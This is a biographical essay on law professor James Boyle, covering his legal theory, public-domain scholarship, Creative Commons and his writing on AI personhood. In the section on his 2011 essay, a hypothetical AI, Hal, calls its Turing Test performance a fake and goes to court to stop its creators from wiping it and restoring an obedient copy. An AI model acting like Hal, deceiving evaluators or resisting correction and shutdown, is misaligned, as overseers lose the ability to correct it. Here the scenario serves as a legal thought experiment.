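# James Boyle: law professor, public-domain scholar and writer on AI personhood

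## Education and early work in legal theory, 1980 to 2000

James Boyle, born in Scotland in 1959, is the William Neal Reynolds Distinguished Professor of Law at Duke University in North Carolina. He is known for defending the public domain against the growth of intellectual property, which includes copyright, patents and trademarks. He is also known for his work on whether an artificial entity, such as a computer program or a genetically engineered animal, could become a legal person.

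Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt it for a limited number of years. It covers the author's particular words, notes or images, but not the facts or ideas in them. The public domain is the material anyone may use without permission, because its protection has expired or never existed. It includes Shakespeare's plays and the laws of physics.

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and to sue and be sued. It need not be human. A corporation, for example, can own land, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Boyle's example of something that is not a person is a chicken. He writes that its owner can sell it, eat it or "dress it in Napoleonic finery", a passage he repeated to Kalb (2024) in *Q&A with James Boyle*. If a legislature banned meat-eating on moral grounds, nobody would think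 that the chicken should therefore vote or own property. The law can protect the chicken without making it a person that can bring legal claims of its own.

### Training and critical legal studies

Boyle earned his first law degree at Glasgow in 1980. *James Boyle*, his entry in Duke University's staff directory, Scholars@Duke, lists a master's degree in law (LL.M.) from Harvard in 1981 and a doctorate (S.J.D.) in 1986. By 1986 he was an associate professor at American University in Washington, and he was still teaching there in 1996. He has also taught at Yale, Harvard, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania, according to Duke Law School's *James Boyle*. He joined Duke in July 2000.

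Boyle's early writing belongs to critical legal studies, a movement that began in American law schools in the late 1970s and held that legal reasoning cannot be separated from political choice. He was one of the writers who explained the movement. Scholars@Duke lists his 1985 introduction to a symposium on it and, from the same year, "The Politics of Reason", a long article that also serves as a guide to the field. He later edited a volume of readings on the movement.

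An example about property in *Is Subjectivity Possible?* (Boyle, 1991) shows the movement's method most clearly. American lawyers had long treated property as a bundle of separate rights that differs from case to case. Owners have different degrees of control over a private house, a public utility and a commercial radio frequency. Most people nonetheless assume that whoever owns a factory must also control it, so they see a challenge to the boss as a challenge to everyone's ownership of their own home. Because the idea of property does not settle whether employees should sit on the company's board, the present arrangement is a choice, even though it looks necessary.

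Critical scholars treated the reading of statutes and precedents the same way. As Boyle summarizes their view, legal interpretation can be fairly determinate, but only because lawyers share expectations about what counts as a good argument, and those expectations are themselves politically charged.

Opponents called this nihilism. Boyle (1986) addressed the charge in *Legal Fiction*, a review of *Law's Empire* by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that even hard cases have right answers. Dworkin compared a judge to someone writing a late chapter of a novel that several authors write in turn: she may give the plot a new direction, but her chapter must fit what came before. Boyle replied that lawyers have often changed the genre as well as the plot. For example, a part of accident law that once dealt in sharply defined rights may turn into a weighing of costs and benefits. An interpretation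 that fitted the law's past would therefore have to fit these changes of genre too.

Boyle thought nihilism followed only from a poor idea of politics as a contest over who wins. He instead described law as a "utopian lexicon", a stock of images of the good life that reformers can draw on. It is harder to say how to choose among these images. Boyle wanted a basis for choosing that was more than liking the outcome but less than a principle that dictates it, so that it could guide a judge's attention without determining her decision.

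### The subject in legal theory

*Is Subjectivity Possible?* criticizes Boyle's fellow critical scholars. They had worked hard to show that law and economics are not objective, but then assumed that what remained was somebody's subjective values, as if it were obvious what a subject is. A "subject" here is the one who knows, chooses or holds rights, as opposed to the object that is known, chosen or owned. Boyle saw the same shift in his students, who arrived believing that law is objective. After ten weeks they decided that judges simply follow their own desires, but they didn't ask what had shaped those desires.

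At the other extreme, French theorists such as Michel Foucault announced the death of the subject, which they regarded as a product of language or power. Boyle agreed only in part. He objected that Marxists, feminists and anthropologists had each found a structure that supposedly explained everything, and that they could not all be right. He also argued that a structure needs minds to carry it and an observer to describe it. He therefore set aside the metaphysics and asked a more practical question: which traits does a theory attribute to its subject, and what purpose do those traits serve in the theory?

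Boyle's main example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, black or white. He also stipulates that they feel neither envy nor altruism. Boyle compares these people to a Chevette, a cheap American car, with all the extras removed, and doubts that they are as basic as they look.

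Boyle imagines two groups behind veils of ignorance, each choosing between two societies. Society A is markedly unequal, but its poorest citizen is slightly richer than the average citizen of society B. Society B is highly egalitarian and can still feed, clothe and house everybody. Rawls designs the first group, whose members choose A because each of them will have more there, whoever they turn out to be. A radical republican, who believes that great disparities of wealth destroy a community, designs the second group. Its members are just as selfish, but one of the things they want for themselves is to live among equals, so they choose B. Both groups reason correctly from self-interest, but they choose differently because their designers gave them different interests.

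Defenders of Rawls replied, as Boyle reports in a note, that Rawls was building a theory of justice, not of human nature, and so needed only the features of a person that bear on justice. Boyle answered that deciding which features everyone ought to have for that purpose is as contentious as describing human nature as a whole. Boyle's argument is the stronger one, but the example shows only that Rawls's choice of traits needs a separate defence, because the veil of ignorance cannot justify it, and not that the choice was wrong.

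Boyle then discusses *Coppage v. Kansas*, a 1915 US Supreme Court decision. A railroad worker named Hedges had to choose between his union and his job, although a Kansas statute forbade employers to impose that choice. Justice Pitney, writing for the majority, accepted that Hedges would have gained by keeping both but found no coercion, because Hedges was free to leave and the railroad was free to dismiss him. Boyle's students attributed the decision to bias in favour of employers. Boyle argues instead that the judges reached it because their idea of a legal subject left out wealth and power, which made Hedges and the railroad equals.

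The artifice was more obvious with corporations. In 1908 the American jurist John Chipman Gray defined a person in law as "a subject of rights and duties". He listed the kinds of person found in various legal systems, including human beings, supernatural beings, animals, ships and corporations. Some of these have no will of their own, and Gray said that how to deal with them was the most difficult question in jurisprudence. In 1935 Felix Cohen, of the sceptical school known as legal realism, thought the difficulty was imaginary. He saw asking where a corporation is, or whether it exists, as a roundabout way of asking whether we want to hold it liable.

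Boyle himself thinks lawyers use several incompatible pictures of the legal subject at once. They treat a corporation as a shield for its shareholders, as a convenient fiction, and as a real being with concerns much like a human's, and they have no theory of when to use which. He calls such a subject postmodern, by analogy with a building that puts minarets beside Victorian ornament, and he does not regret the looseness, because it leaves room for reform. For example, a woman who stabs her violent husband while he sleeps cannot plead self-defence under the ordinary rule, since nothing threatened her at that moment. The lawyers who devised the battered-spouse defence kept the old category but changed the person it described, by arguing that the relevant period was five years, not five minutes.

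The article deals with workers, wives and corporations, but Boyle uses some of the same vocabulary in his later work on machines. His 2024 book *The Line* describes the boundary between persons and things as "between subject and object". It would be a guess to say that the article led to the book. When Kalb asked what had inspired the book, Boyle answered with its opening page and two thought experiments, and did not mention the article.

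Boyle's doubts about the unified subject also conflicted with his moral views, as he admitted in *Anachronism of the Moral Sentiments?* (Boyle, 1999), an article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Integrity presupposes a coherent self, so it is hard to see what it could mean if a person is a shifting collection of roles. Yet Boyle pointed out that postmodernist academics who reject the notion still condemn a senator for lacking integrity and admire Nelson Mandela for having a great deal of it. Integrity is a useful virtue where people disagree about morals, because one can praise a person for keeping to their principles without sharing them. Boyle wondered whether this regard for integrity was a coelacanth, a living fossil from an earlier epoch.

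Boyle begins his answer with Dworkin, who had made integrity the chief virtue of law. He argues that many moral assumptions rest on an opposition between self-interest and morality that is reasonable but incomplete. He then compares two of David Hume's arguments, that no "ought" follows from an "is" and that past experience cannot prove anything about the future. He uses the comparison to argue for welcoming the conflicts within moral and legal traditions. Boyle calls this answer unsatisfactory and warns the reader that the admission is not merely rhetorical.

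### The romantic author and John Moore's spleen

By then Boyle was writing mostly about intellectual property. He has dated the change to about 1988 or 1989, when he came to think that legal theory could make sense of debates other people were already having. A 1988 article, summarised on his biography page, *James Boyle*, combines both interests. A televised mock hearing at which three Supreme Court justices considered who wrote Shakespeare's plays prompted it. Boyle argued that lawyers reading the Constitution and critics reading *Hamlet* rely on the same romantic picture of the author.

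That picture is central to his first book on the subject, *Shamans, Software, and Spleens* (1996). Some lists date the book to 1997, but that is the year of the paperback, according to Open Library, and reviews were appearing by May 1996.

The book starts from a contradiction. Lawyers and economists sometimes say that people will produce too little information unless the law lets them own it, and at other times that information must circulate freely for markets and democracies to work well. Both claims are plausible, but a judge cannot tell from either one which to apply in a given case. Boyle argues that judges and legislators resolve the contradiction by picturing a solitary genius who makes something new out of very little, and then giving the property right to whoever most resembles that figure. In his view, the results are both unjust and inefficient, because the law creates too many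 rights, gives them to the wrong people, and undervalues the sources creators draw on and the audiences they serve.

The shamans in the title of Boyle's *Shamans, Software, and Spleens* are among those who lose out, because a healer's knowledge of plants belongs to a whole people and has no single author, so a foreign company may take it as raw material. Samuelson (1996), in *The Quest for Enabling Metaphors for Law and Lawyering*, retells Boyle's example of the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar, which people there had long used against diabetes. The plant's reputation led a Western company to study it and develop a drug for Hodgkin's disease, worth $100 million a year. Madagascar received none of the money. As part of his argument, Boyle makes the practical point that a country that earns nothing from its forests will cut them down, along with whatever other medicines they hold.

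Doctors at the University of California removed the spleen of John Moore, a leukaemia patient, as part of his treatment. Researchers discovered that his cells produced unusually large quantities of lymphokines, proteins that help regulate the immune system. They patented a cell line derived from his cells and licensed the patent to a drug company. One estimate put the commercial value at three billion dollars. When Moore found out, he sued for conversion, the civil wrong of treating another person's property as one's own. A California appeal court sided with him in 1988, but the state's supreme court ruled in 1990 that he had no property right in the cells.

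As Boyle describes it, the supreme court reasoned that Moore could not own his cells because property would obstruct the exchange of information on which research depends, but that the researchers could own the cell line because without property nobody would have a reason to do the research. The court could have used either argument against either party. Boyle argues that ideas about authorship decided the case. The judges saw nothing original in Moore's genetic information, which they regarded as "naturally occurring raw material", but they saw ingenuity in what the researchers had done with it. The publisher's description of the book sums up the result as the doctor as artist and the patient as "public domain".

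Samuelson, then a law professor at Pittsburgh, called this criticism "witheringly good" but said it missed the court's strongest point. If Moore owned his cells, every scientist who used a patient's tissue without permission would be liable, including those who never sold anything, and medical research would suffer. She noted that Boyle did not dispute this. He offered no argument from justice or efficiency for Moore's claim, and he found privacy a weak basis for it, since nobody would think worse of Moore for his genes and only a specialist could read them.

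Boyle does not appear to have published a reply, but his discussion of the case partly answers Samuelson's objection. A patent on a cell line can also keep other laboratories from doing their work, and the judges did not consider that harm. This is a reason to weigh both sides' claims by the same standard, but it is no reason to think that Moore should have won, and Samuelson's objection still holds on that question.

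The law professor Mark Lemley (1997) made a broader criticism in his review, *Romantic Authorship and the Rhetoric of Property*. He granted that the romantic author might have merits as a legal argument but held that it does not explain very much. The Moore case partly supports him. The image of the author fits the opinion well, but so does the simpler explanation that the judges wanted to protect a growing industry and used whatever language would do that.

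In *The Author-ization of Information*, a review for teachers of writing, Amore objected to the preface, where Boyle makes fun of French academics who theorise about authorship. The jokes are odd given that the 1991 article opens with a long quotation from Foucault. Amore also picked out Boyle's speculation that people might one day make animal hybrids or thinking computers and defend a kind of slavery on the ground that these beings were their makers' original creations. The idea must have looked marginal in the 1990s, but Boyle returned to it in a 2011 essay.

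## The public domain: Boyle's argument and the institutions built on it

Between *Shamans, Software, and Spleens* (1996) and the 2011 essay, Boyle wrote mainly about the public domain. In that book he had explained why courts and legislatures grant too many intellectual property rights. He then examined how those rights harm everyone else and who might organise against them.

### Limits as part of the right

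Boyle accepts the usual economic argument for copyright and patents, and calls himself "a fan" of intellectual property. In *The Public Domain* (Boyle, 2008), he explains the argument by comparing a petunia with a digital copy of *Madame Bovary*. A farmer can withhold a petunia from anyone who won't pay, and two people cannot both take home the same plant. But any number of people can read the digital novel, and it is hard to shut out those who haven't paid. If copyists can undercut the original, publishers may stop investing in novels, and drug companies in antibiotics. So the state gives the author or inventor a right to forbid copying, which puts her in the farmer's position. Boyle likes this arrangement partly because it lets readers and customers, rather than a ministry of culture, decide what is worth making.

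Boyle objects when copyright outlasts its purpose. He says most owners expect to earn everything they ever will from a work within five or ten years. The remaining decades bring in money only if the work becomes a lasting favourite. Those extra years cost the owner nothing, but the public pays higher prices for the few works still on sale and often cannot get the others at all.

Boyle had already made a legal version of this point. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights "for limited Times" to promote the progress of science and the useful arts. In *A Politics of Intellectual Property*, Boyle (1997) concludes that the limits are as much a part of copyright as the power to forbid copying. One such limit is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

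Boyle criticized the White Paper, a 1995 report in which the Clinton administration proposed copyright rules for the internet. Some people had suggested a generous fair use rule so that poorer Americans would not be cut off from information. The administration replied that copyright owners should not have to pay a "tax" for that purpose. Boyle rewrote the report's paragraph with fair use as the starting point, making stronger copyright a tax on readers and future authors, and the reasoning worked just as well. He compared the administration's position to that of a developer who takes public money to build a stadium in Washington and then calls his own side of the deal a subsidy to the city.

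### The second enclosure movement

In *Master of the Public Domain*, a 2010 profile in the Duke Chronicle, Boyle says copyright has grown "in every dimension". It lasts longer, it covers more kinds of work, and people now need permission to use much smaller fragments. Early rap groups such as Public Enemy sometimes built songs from thousands of samples, whereas a musician today may be unable to afford even one. Boyle thinks judges have been more willing to protect borrowing in jazz, which they are more likely to listen to.

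The growth in copyright's coverage is easy to overlook. Americans once had to follow minor formalities to obtain a copyright. Now they get one automatically whenever they write or record something, whether they want it or not. In a post on his website, The Public Domain (2009), Boyle points out that this change extended copyright to home movies, posters and locally made teaching materials, whose makers mostly had no commercial plans for them.

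Other rights grew too. Companies obtained patents on human genes and on a sealed peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Congress gave the US Olympic Committee control of the word "Olympic", and the committee allowed a Special Olympics for disabled athletes but refused to allow a Gay Olympics. The Supreme Court treated the refusal as an owner's use of its property, not as censorship. In 1996 American officials proposed a treaty that would have let database compilers own facts. Scientists, civil liberties groups and part of the database industry opposed it, though the fiercest objections concerned baseball statistics, and the United States dropped the plan.

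In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, Boyle (2003) called this expansion a second enclosure movement. In the first, between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, English landowners fenced off land that villagers had farmed and grazed in common. Defenders of enclosure say that it prevented overgrazing and gave owners a reason to invest in the soil. Boyle argues that ideas, genes and culture are now being fenced off in a similar way, and that the old defence is much weaker here. Sheep use up grass that other sheep need, but copying a poem does not use it up, so preventing overgrazing is no reason to fence in ideas. Somebody still has to pay for the poem to be written, so the case for ownership depends on incentives alone, and it will be stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

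### A book from 1980, and the 93 percent

The change in length is the simplest to measure. The Copyright Act of 1909 set a term of 28 years, which the owner could renew for another 28, according to the New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019). An act of 1976 replaced this, for new works, with the author's life plus 50 years, and an act of 1998 added 20 more. Suppose that an American published a novel in 1980 and died in 2010:

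| Rule | Copyright lasts through |
|---|---|
| 28 years, without renewal | 2008 |
| 28 years, renewed for another 28 | 2036 |
| Life plus 50 years, the law in 1980 | 2060 |
| Life plus 70 years, the law since 1998 | 2080 |

The novel will have been under copyright for a century. If she had written it as an employee, her employer's copyright would last 95 years from publication, through 2075.

Under the 1909 act, most works never reached the second term because their owners did not apply for it. Boyle often says that owners did not renew 93 percent of book copyrights and 85 percent of all copyrights. Both numbers appear to come from a study that Barbara Ringer of the US Copyright Office published in 1961. Wilkin (2017), in *How Large Is the "Public Domain"?*, questions the study's reliability and observes that it has had an outsized influence on discussions of the subject.

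Ringer found that owners had renewed 7 percent of the works registered in "Class A" in the fiscal year 1932, so 93 percent were not renewed. Class A was the official category for books, but it also included pamphlets, newspaper articles and advertisements. A sample of 1,038 entries from the office's pamphlet volume contained 252 advertisements and 216 product manuals, but only 75 items that were plainly books. Few people renew the copyright in a product manual, so including such works lowers the overall renewal rate. Carlstone's *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932* puts the rate for books alone at 26 to 33 percent, which means that 67 to 74 percent of their copyrights lapsed.

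Boyle also applies the 93 percent to books from 1953, although Ringer measured 1932 and renewal was becoming more common. HathiTrust, a digital library, reports that owners had renewed 51 percent of the works it checked. Its books came from research libraries, so they were probably more valuable than average. Boyle's claim that most owners had no use for a second term still holds for the 1932 books, but owners of the books that libraries chose to keep were more evenly split.

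The renewal rule also moved works into the public domain when their owners had disappeared. Without it, these works remain in copyright as "orphan works", which nobody can license because nobody can find the owner. Films are especially difficult because the script, footage and soundtrack may each have a different owner. Boyle reports estimates that most of the films in American libraries are orphan works. Some are on nitrate stock and are decaying while archivists search for the owners.

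### Does more property mean more innovation?

Boyle thinks legislators reason that if some copyright produces some songs, more copyright must produce more songs. He gives two reasons why this is false. First, extending the copyright on an existing book cannot have encouraged anyone to write it. Second, authors need material to work from, so each new right may encourage one author while raising the next one's costs. The Public Domain post quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that, under modern rules, *Romeo and Juliet* would have infringed Arthur Brooke's earlier poem about the same lovers.

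The White Paper's defenders argued that because the internet makes copying almost free, publishers will not put valuable work online unless the law protects it more strongly. Boyle replied in 1997 that the internet also cuts the cost of advertising and distribution, so some publishers can earn as much with weaker rights. He pointed to the makers of the computer game *Doom*, who gave away part of it to sell the rest, and to software companies that charged for technical help. He accepts the argument for strong rights where research is expensive and copying is cheap, as with new drugs.

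This reply shows that costs moved in both directions, but not which change was larger. Boyle complained that the White Paper never examined how much protection the internet required, but his essay doesn't estimate it either. He tested the idea himself by publishing *The Public Domain* free online as well as in print, believing this would increase sales. The test is of limited use to a novelist, since Boyle had a professor's salary and could afford to lose sales if he was wrong.

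Some people defend long copyright as fair to authors, whatever its economic effects. In 2009 Boyle posted about *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's 1953 novel about book burning. Under the law in force when it was published, the novel would have entered the public domain on 1 January 2010, but Congress had extended its copyright twice, delaying its entry until 2049. A reader named Kate objected in the comments that Bradbury was still alive, that other people should think up their own ideas, and that it was high-handed of professors to give his rights away. Boyle answered that Bradbury had written the book in return for 56 years of copyright; if someone agrees to paint a fence for $10 and later asks for $20, a customer who pays $10 has taken nothing from him.

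This is a good answer to a retroactive extension, but it applies to little else. The 1980 novel's author published it under a law that already promised her life plus 50 years, so Boyle's bargain argument applies only to the final twenty years, from 2061 to 2080. Against the rest of the term, he has to rely on the public's interest in reuse, and someone who believes that authors have a natural right to control their work will not find that decisive.

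Another reader, Thomas, objected that most of Boyle's examples of fruitful borrowing did not support him. Disney's *Snow White* and *The Little Mermaid*, for instance, drew on the Brothers Grimm and Hans Christian Andersen, who had been dead for more than 70 years, so a term of life plus 70 would not have stopped either film. Boyle replied that any famous borrowing he could name would naturally be legal, and that the harm lies in works nobody was allowed to make. He is surely right, but harm of this kind is very hard to measure.

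### Cultural environmentalism

Boyle argued in 1997 that few people complained about stronger intellectual property rights because the gains go to a few well-organised owners, while the losses, though large in total, are spread thinly over everyone else. When Congress lengthens copyright, an author's heirs know exactly what they have gained, but a school that pays slightly more for a novel may not notice and has little reason to hire a lobbyist. Boyle compared this to a power station whose owners keep the profits while people far away lose their fish to acid rain.

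Boyle wanted to copy the way the environmental movement had got round the same problem. In the 1950s, some Americans cared about a particular lake or bird but didn't see themselves as having a common cause. They learned from ecology how living systems depend on one another, and from welfare economics that markets let polluters pass their costs on to others. A duck hunter trying to save a marsh could then see that he was also protecting the water supply and was on the same side as the birdwatchers. Boyle thought that librarians, software developers, biographers and biotechnology researchers were in a similar position because they lacked the idea of a public domain that they all used. He wrote that "we have to 'invent' the public domain before we can save it".

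This programme became known as cultural environmentalism. Boyle expected the objection that pollution threatens life on earth while this is only intellectual property, and he answered that he was comparing the form of the two problems, not their seriousness. He was also wary of his own economic language. The conservationist Aldo Leopold had warned in the 1940s that people who love a species with no market value end up inventing one. Boyle feared that defenders of the public domain would do the same, and would lose sight of education and free speech because neither fits well into a theory of prices.

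Boyle's own evidence suggests a practical weakness in his analogy with the environmental movement, which is that the loss of a book nobody reprinted isn't visible in the way pollution is. He quotes a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency who thought colour television had been a bonanza for the movement, because viewers could see yellow waste pouring into a blue river.

### Duke and the Center for the Study of the Public Domain

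Boyle noted in 1997 that, until very recently, no organisation had existed mainly to protect the public domain. In 2002, two years after he moved to Duke, its law school opened one, the Center for the Study of the Public Domain. Accounts differ on whether he founded it alone. The author's note in his 2008 book and the Duke Chronicle both call him "co-founder", but neither names a partner. His faculty page at Duke Law School, which is the better authority, calls him "founder". Jennifer Jenkins, his co-author on several later projects, directs the Center.

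The Center supports research on intellectual property, but it is probably best known for Public Domain Day. Every 1 January it publicises the works whose copyright has just expired. Because of the 1998 extension, no copyrights on published works expired in the United States until 2019, so the Center instead listed works that would have entered the public domain under the older law. The annual releases have since resumed. On 1 January 2026, works published in 1930 entered the US public domain, including William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* and Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon*.

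### Creative Commons and its offshoots

Automatic copyright makes it harder for people to share their work. A teacher who puts a worksheet online may be happy for others to use it, but by default they need her permission, so a cautious school will not use it. Creative Commons, which Boyle started with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and others, offers people like her a standard public licence. Boyle sat on its board from 2002 to 2009 and chaired it in the last year.

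The author keeps the copyright and attaches a licence that gives everyone permission in advance, on conditions she chooses from a short list. Users must credit her. She may also forbid commercial use, forbid adaptations, or require anyone who adapts the work to release the new version on the same terms. Software can read the licence, so a search engine can find material that is free to use. *The Public Domain* carries a licence that allows non-commercial copying and adaptation, provided that users credit Boyle and release any adaptations on the same terms. He later released *The Line* in the same way.

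The licences depend on copyright. If someone breaks a licence's conditions, they lose its permission and the author can sue them for infringement. The licences are therefore consistent with Boyle's claim to be a fan of the copyright system. They don't fix the system's worst failure, orphan works, because only an owner can grant a licence and the owner of an orphan work can't be found. Their greatest success has been in universities. Boyle told the Z. Smith Reynolds Foundation he was proudest that they had become the standard for open-access scholarship, which anyone can read without paying.

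Boyle also co-founded Science Commons, which tried to do for scientific and technical data what Creative Commons had done for culture. Among other things, it drafted standard contracts for laboratories that exchange materials such as cell lines, the kind of property at issue in John Moore's case. He led the steering committee that set up ccLearn, a division for open teaching materials, and published an article on its aims in 2007. Creative Commons later absorbed both. Boyle has also served on the board of the Public Library of Science, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals.

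### The Hargreaves Review

Boyle got a chance to influence legislation in Britain. In November 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, commissioned a review of whether intellectual property law was holding back economic growth. He cited a remark by Google's founders that they could never have started their company in Britain. Ian Hargreaves, a professor and former newspaper editor, led the review, and Boyle was one of five expert advisers.

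The report appeared in May 2011, after about five months' work. Boyle reproduces its central finding in *Bio*, the biographical page of his website. Hargreaves asked whether laws meant to encourage innovation were now obstructing it, and wrote that "the short answer is: yes". One of his examples was that copyright prevented medical researchers from using computers to search published studies for new treatments.

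Hargreaves recommended that ministers base policy on evidence rather than lobbying. He also proposed a licensing scheme for orphan works, an online exchange where people could buy and sell copyright licences, and new exceptions for parody, private copying, library archiving and the computer analysis of texts for research.

Boyle has said that, "amazingly enough", the government implemented the report, and it mostly did. Parliament authorised the orphan works scheme in 2013, and regulations in 2014 introduced the exceptions for parody, archiving and non-commercial text analysis. Rules made the same year also let people make personal copies of music they had bought, but the High Court quashed that exception in 2015 after musicians' organisations challenged it. The exchange became a voluntary industry project. Boyle's side still won more from this review than it had from Congress in the previous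 decade, although the British reforms did not change the length of copyright.

### Comics, a casebook and prizes

Boyle has also tried to reach people who don't read law reviews. He produced *Bound by Law?* (2006), a comic about a documentary film-maker who needs to understand fair use, with Jenkins and the law professor and artist Keith Aoki. A later comic, *Theft: A History of Music*, follows two thousand years of musical borrowing and attempts to stop it, from Plato to rap. Readers can download both for free.

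In 2014 he and Jenkins published an intellectual property casebook on the same principle. The print version cost $29.99, about $130 less than its competitors, and the electronic version was free. Teachers can also use single chapters, which Boyle likened to buying a song instead of the whole album. The book had reached its sixth edition by 2024.

The two have also applied the argument to their own employer, Duke. Their 2021 article "Mark of the Devil" is about universities that make trademark threats the law does not support, and Duke was the university most often accused of this.

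Boyle won the World Technology Award for Law in 2003 for his work on the public domain and the enclosure movement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, later gave him its Pioneer Award.

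## The 2011 essay that brought Boyle to AI personhood

Boyle had speculated briefly about animal hybrids and thinking computers in *Shamans, Software, and Spleens*. In 2010 he returned to them in an essay on how American constitutional law might classify such beings. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published it on 9 March 2011 in a series called "The Future of the Constitution", which Jeffrey Rosen and Benjamin Wittes edited. Most of the other contributors wrote about more immediate subjects. A post on The Public Domain lists essays on internet filtering, brain scans in criminal trials and government monitoring of computer networks.

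Boyle's 2011 essay *Endowed by Their Creator?* takes its title from the Declaration of Independence, which holds that all men "are endowed by their Creator with certain unalienable Rights". Boyle asks whether human beings, as the creators of an artificial mind or a new species, would owe it any rights.

Boyle explained why he chose the subject in a podcast interview, Strike Graph's *Redefining Personhood* (2025). He has found it best to work on cases that existing rules do not quite cover, and personhood has several. Within his lifetime, the usual sign of death moved from the heart to the brain, and relatives in a hospital waiting room may now disagree about whether a grandfather whose heart is still beating is alive. Boyle thought that people would inevitably build something that raised the same kind of doubt. He has also loved science fiction since he was a small child.

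### Hal and Vanna

Boyle begins with two imaginary beings. The first, Hal, is a computer program whose neural networks evolve. The versions that do well at tasks such as recognising faces get more computing power and make slightly altered copies of themselves, and most of the copies fail. His programmers want him to pass the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human by their typed answers. After many generations, Hal wins the Loebner Prize, a real contest based on the test, by complaining about his boss, flirting, writing bad poetry and losing track of his sentences.

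Hal then stops talking to his programmers. In a manifesto, he calls his performance "one huge fake", like a human pretending to be a mollusc, and says he would rather work on factoring polynomials. He tells the FBI that he has been kidnapped. He also files for habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner, and cites the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. He wants a court to stop his creators from wiping him and restarting from an earlier, more obedient copy. He also claims the prize money. Under the contest's actual rules, if nobody else was clearly entitled to the award, the organisers would hold it in trust until the winning program could legally own it.

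Vanna is a transgenic organism, which Boyle calls a chimera, meaning that she has DNA from two or more species. Her inventor, Dr F.N. Stein, sells her as a sex doll. Human DNA gives her the appearance of a woman in her twenties, and the rest of her comes from a roundworm. She has no brainstem, and her only response to touch is to wriggle.

Dr Stein wants to patent Vanna. In 1987 the US Patent and Trademark Office announced that it would not grant patents on human beings, and advised applicants to write "non-human" into any claim that might otherwise cover one. His lawyers therefore describe Vanna as a "non-plant, non-human multicellular organism". They add that if her patent is invalid, so are hundreds of existing patents on animals with some human DNA, including laboratory mice used to study cancer. The Moral Majority, a conservative Christian group, and an association of Nevada sex workers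 demand that the police intervene, on grounds ranging from slavery to unfair competition.

The two examples separate a mind from a human body, which normally come together. Hal can argue for his rights but has no body, while Vanna looks human but has no mind.

Boyle expected readers to dismiss all this as fantasy. He admitted that researchers had been promising human-level AI since the 1960s and had been wrong, but he had more evidence from biology. The essay opens with a Stanford scientist's plan for mice whose brains would consist entirely of human cells; if the brains began to develop a human structure, the researchers would kill the mice. Another team had already bred sheep whose cells were 15 percent human, as a possible source of transplant organs. Boyle asked readers to compare the technology of 1910 with that of 2000, and then to say whether the next ninety years would really produce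 nothing stranger than Hal and Vanna.

The AI half of the forecast took much less time. Chatbots that could converse fluently reached the general public in 2022, although Boyle (2024) denies in *The Line* that they are conscious.

### No general theory of personhood

Many American liberals see constitutional history as the gradual extension of rights from white men to everyone. On that view, Hal and Vanna might be next. Boyle points out that the earlier campaigns, though politically difficult, could make the simple argument that women and African Americans are human and that all humans are entitled to be legal persons.

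That argument works because the law does not require human beings to qualify as persons. It has no general theory of what a person is, and a human who cannot speak, plan or feel anything is still a person. Hal and Vanna are not presumed to be persons, so somebody has to say what they would need to show. The Constitution contains no standard for this, and Boyle expected judges to borrow one from science. The Supreme Court had done so in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, which tied a woman's rights to the stages of fetal development.

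He examines two possible standards, the Turing Test and genetic similarity, because people tend to attribute their special status to the human mind, the human species or both. They also switch between the two. They cite language or moral reasoning to explain why a chimpanzee is not a person, but say that a man in a coma, who has neither, is a person because he is human. Some legal scholars had tried to combine the standards. Boyle cites a 2008 article by Ryan Hagglund, which proposed that the more human a creature looked, the fewer mental abilities it would need to count as human.

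### The Turing Test in court

The Turing Test has attractions for a lawyer. It is fairly simple and gives a definite answer. It also makes the questioner judge a mind without seeing the body, much as civil rights campaigners asked people to look past skin colour. Babies would fail it, but they are already persons and would not have to take it.

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room with a book of rules. When someone passes in Chinese characters, he looks up their shapes and passes back the characters the rules prescribe. People outside may believe they are having a conversation, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise imitate understanding without having any.

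Turing had answered an earlier version of this objection in his original article, pointing out that nobody has direct evidence of anyone else's mind. Someone who demands more than convincing conversation from a machine should demand more from other people too, and would end up unsure that anyone else is conscious. As Boyle puts it, Turing asks whether you are certain that you are not a complicated version of Searle's room.

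If a machine asked why it faced a higher burden of proof than humans, Boyle thinks judges would bluntly reply, "We're the entities who wrote the Constitution, that's who." They would take human consciousness for granted and treat the Turing Test as one argument among many. To accept it, they would have to agree both that personhood depends on consciousness and that successful imitation proves consciousness. If Turing could not persuade leading philosophers in a thought experiment, Boyle doubts that he would persuade five Supreme Court justices in a real case. Hal's chances are better than most, because he rejected the test after passing it and because his code evolved instead of coming straight from a programmer.

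This is a convincing forecast of what judges would do, but it does not refute Turing. The men who wrote the Constitution could have given the same reply to the people they enslaved. Boyle says only that judges will reason this way "for better or worse".

Adopting the test would also let a company avoid its obligations by crippling its computers just before they could pass it. Anyone who objected would have to argue that a machine close to becoming conscious has a right to do so, and Boyle expected that argument to turn immediately into one about abortion.

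### Seventy percent human

Genetic similarity, though it looks more scientific, would make a pumpkin closer to being human than Vanna is, by Dr Stein's figures. He says that Vanna shares 70 percent of her genome with humans, compared with 75 percent for a pumpkin, 85 for a mouse and 99 for a chimpanzee.

Boyle's first complaint is that such percentages compare the structure of genes and ignore what the genes do. A small difference in one gene can have large effects, and the same gene can produce different proteins, or different amounts of them, in two species. Even a better measure would not show which similarities matter. A court might look only at genes connected with speech or intelligence, but it would first have to decide that those are the traits that count, and a trait almost never depends on a single gene.

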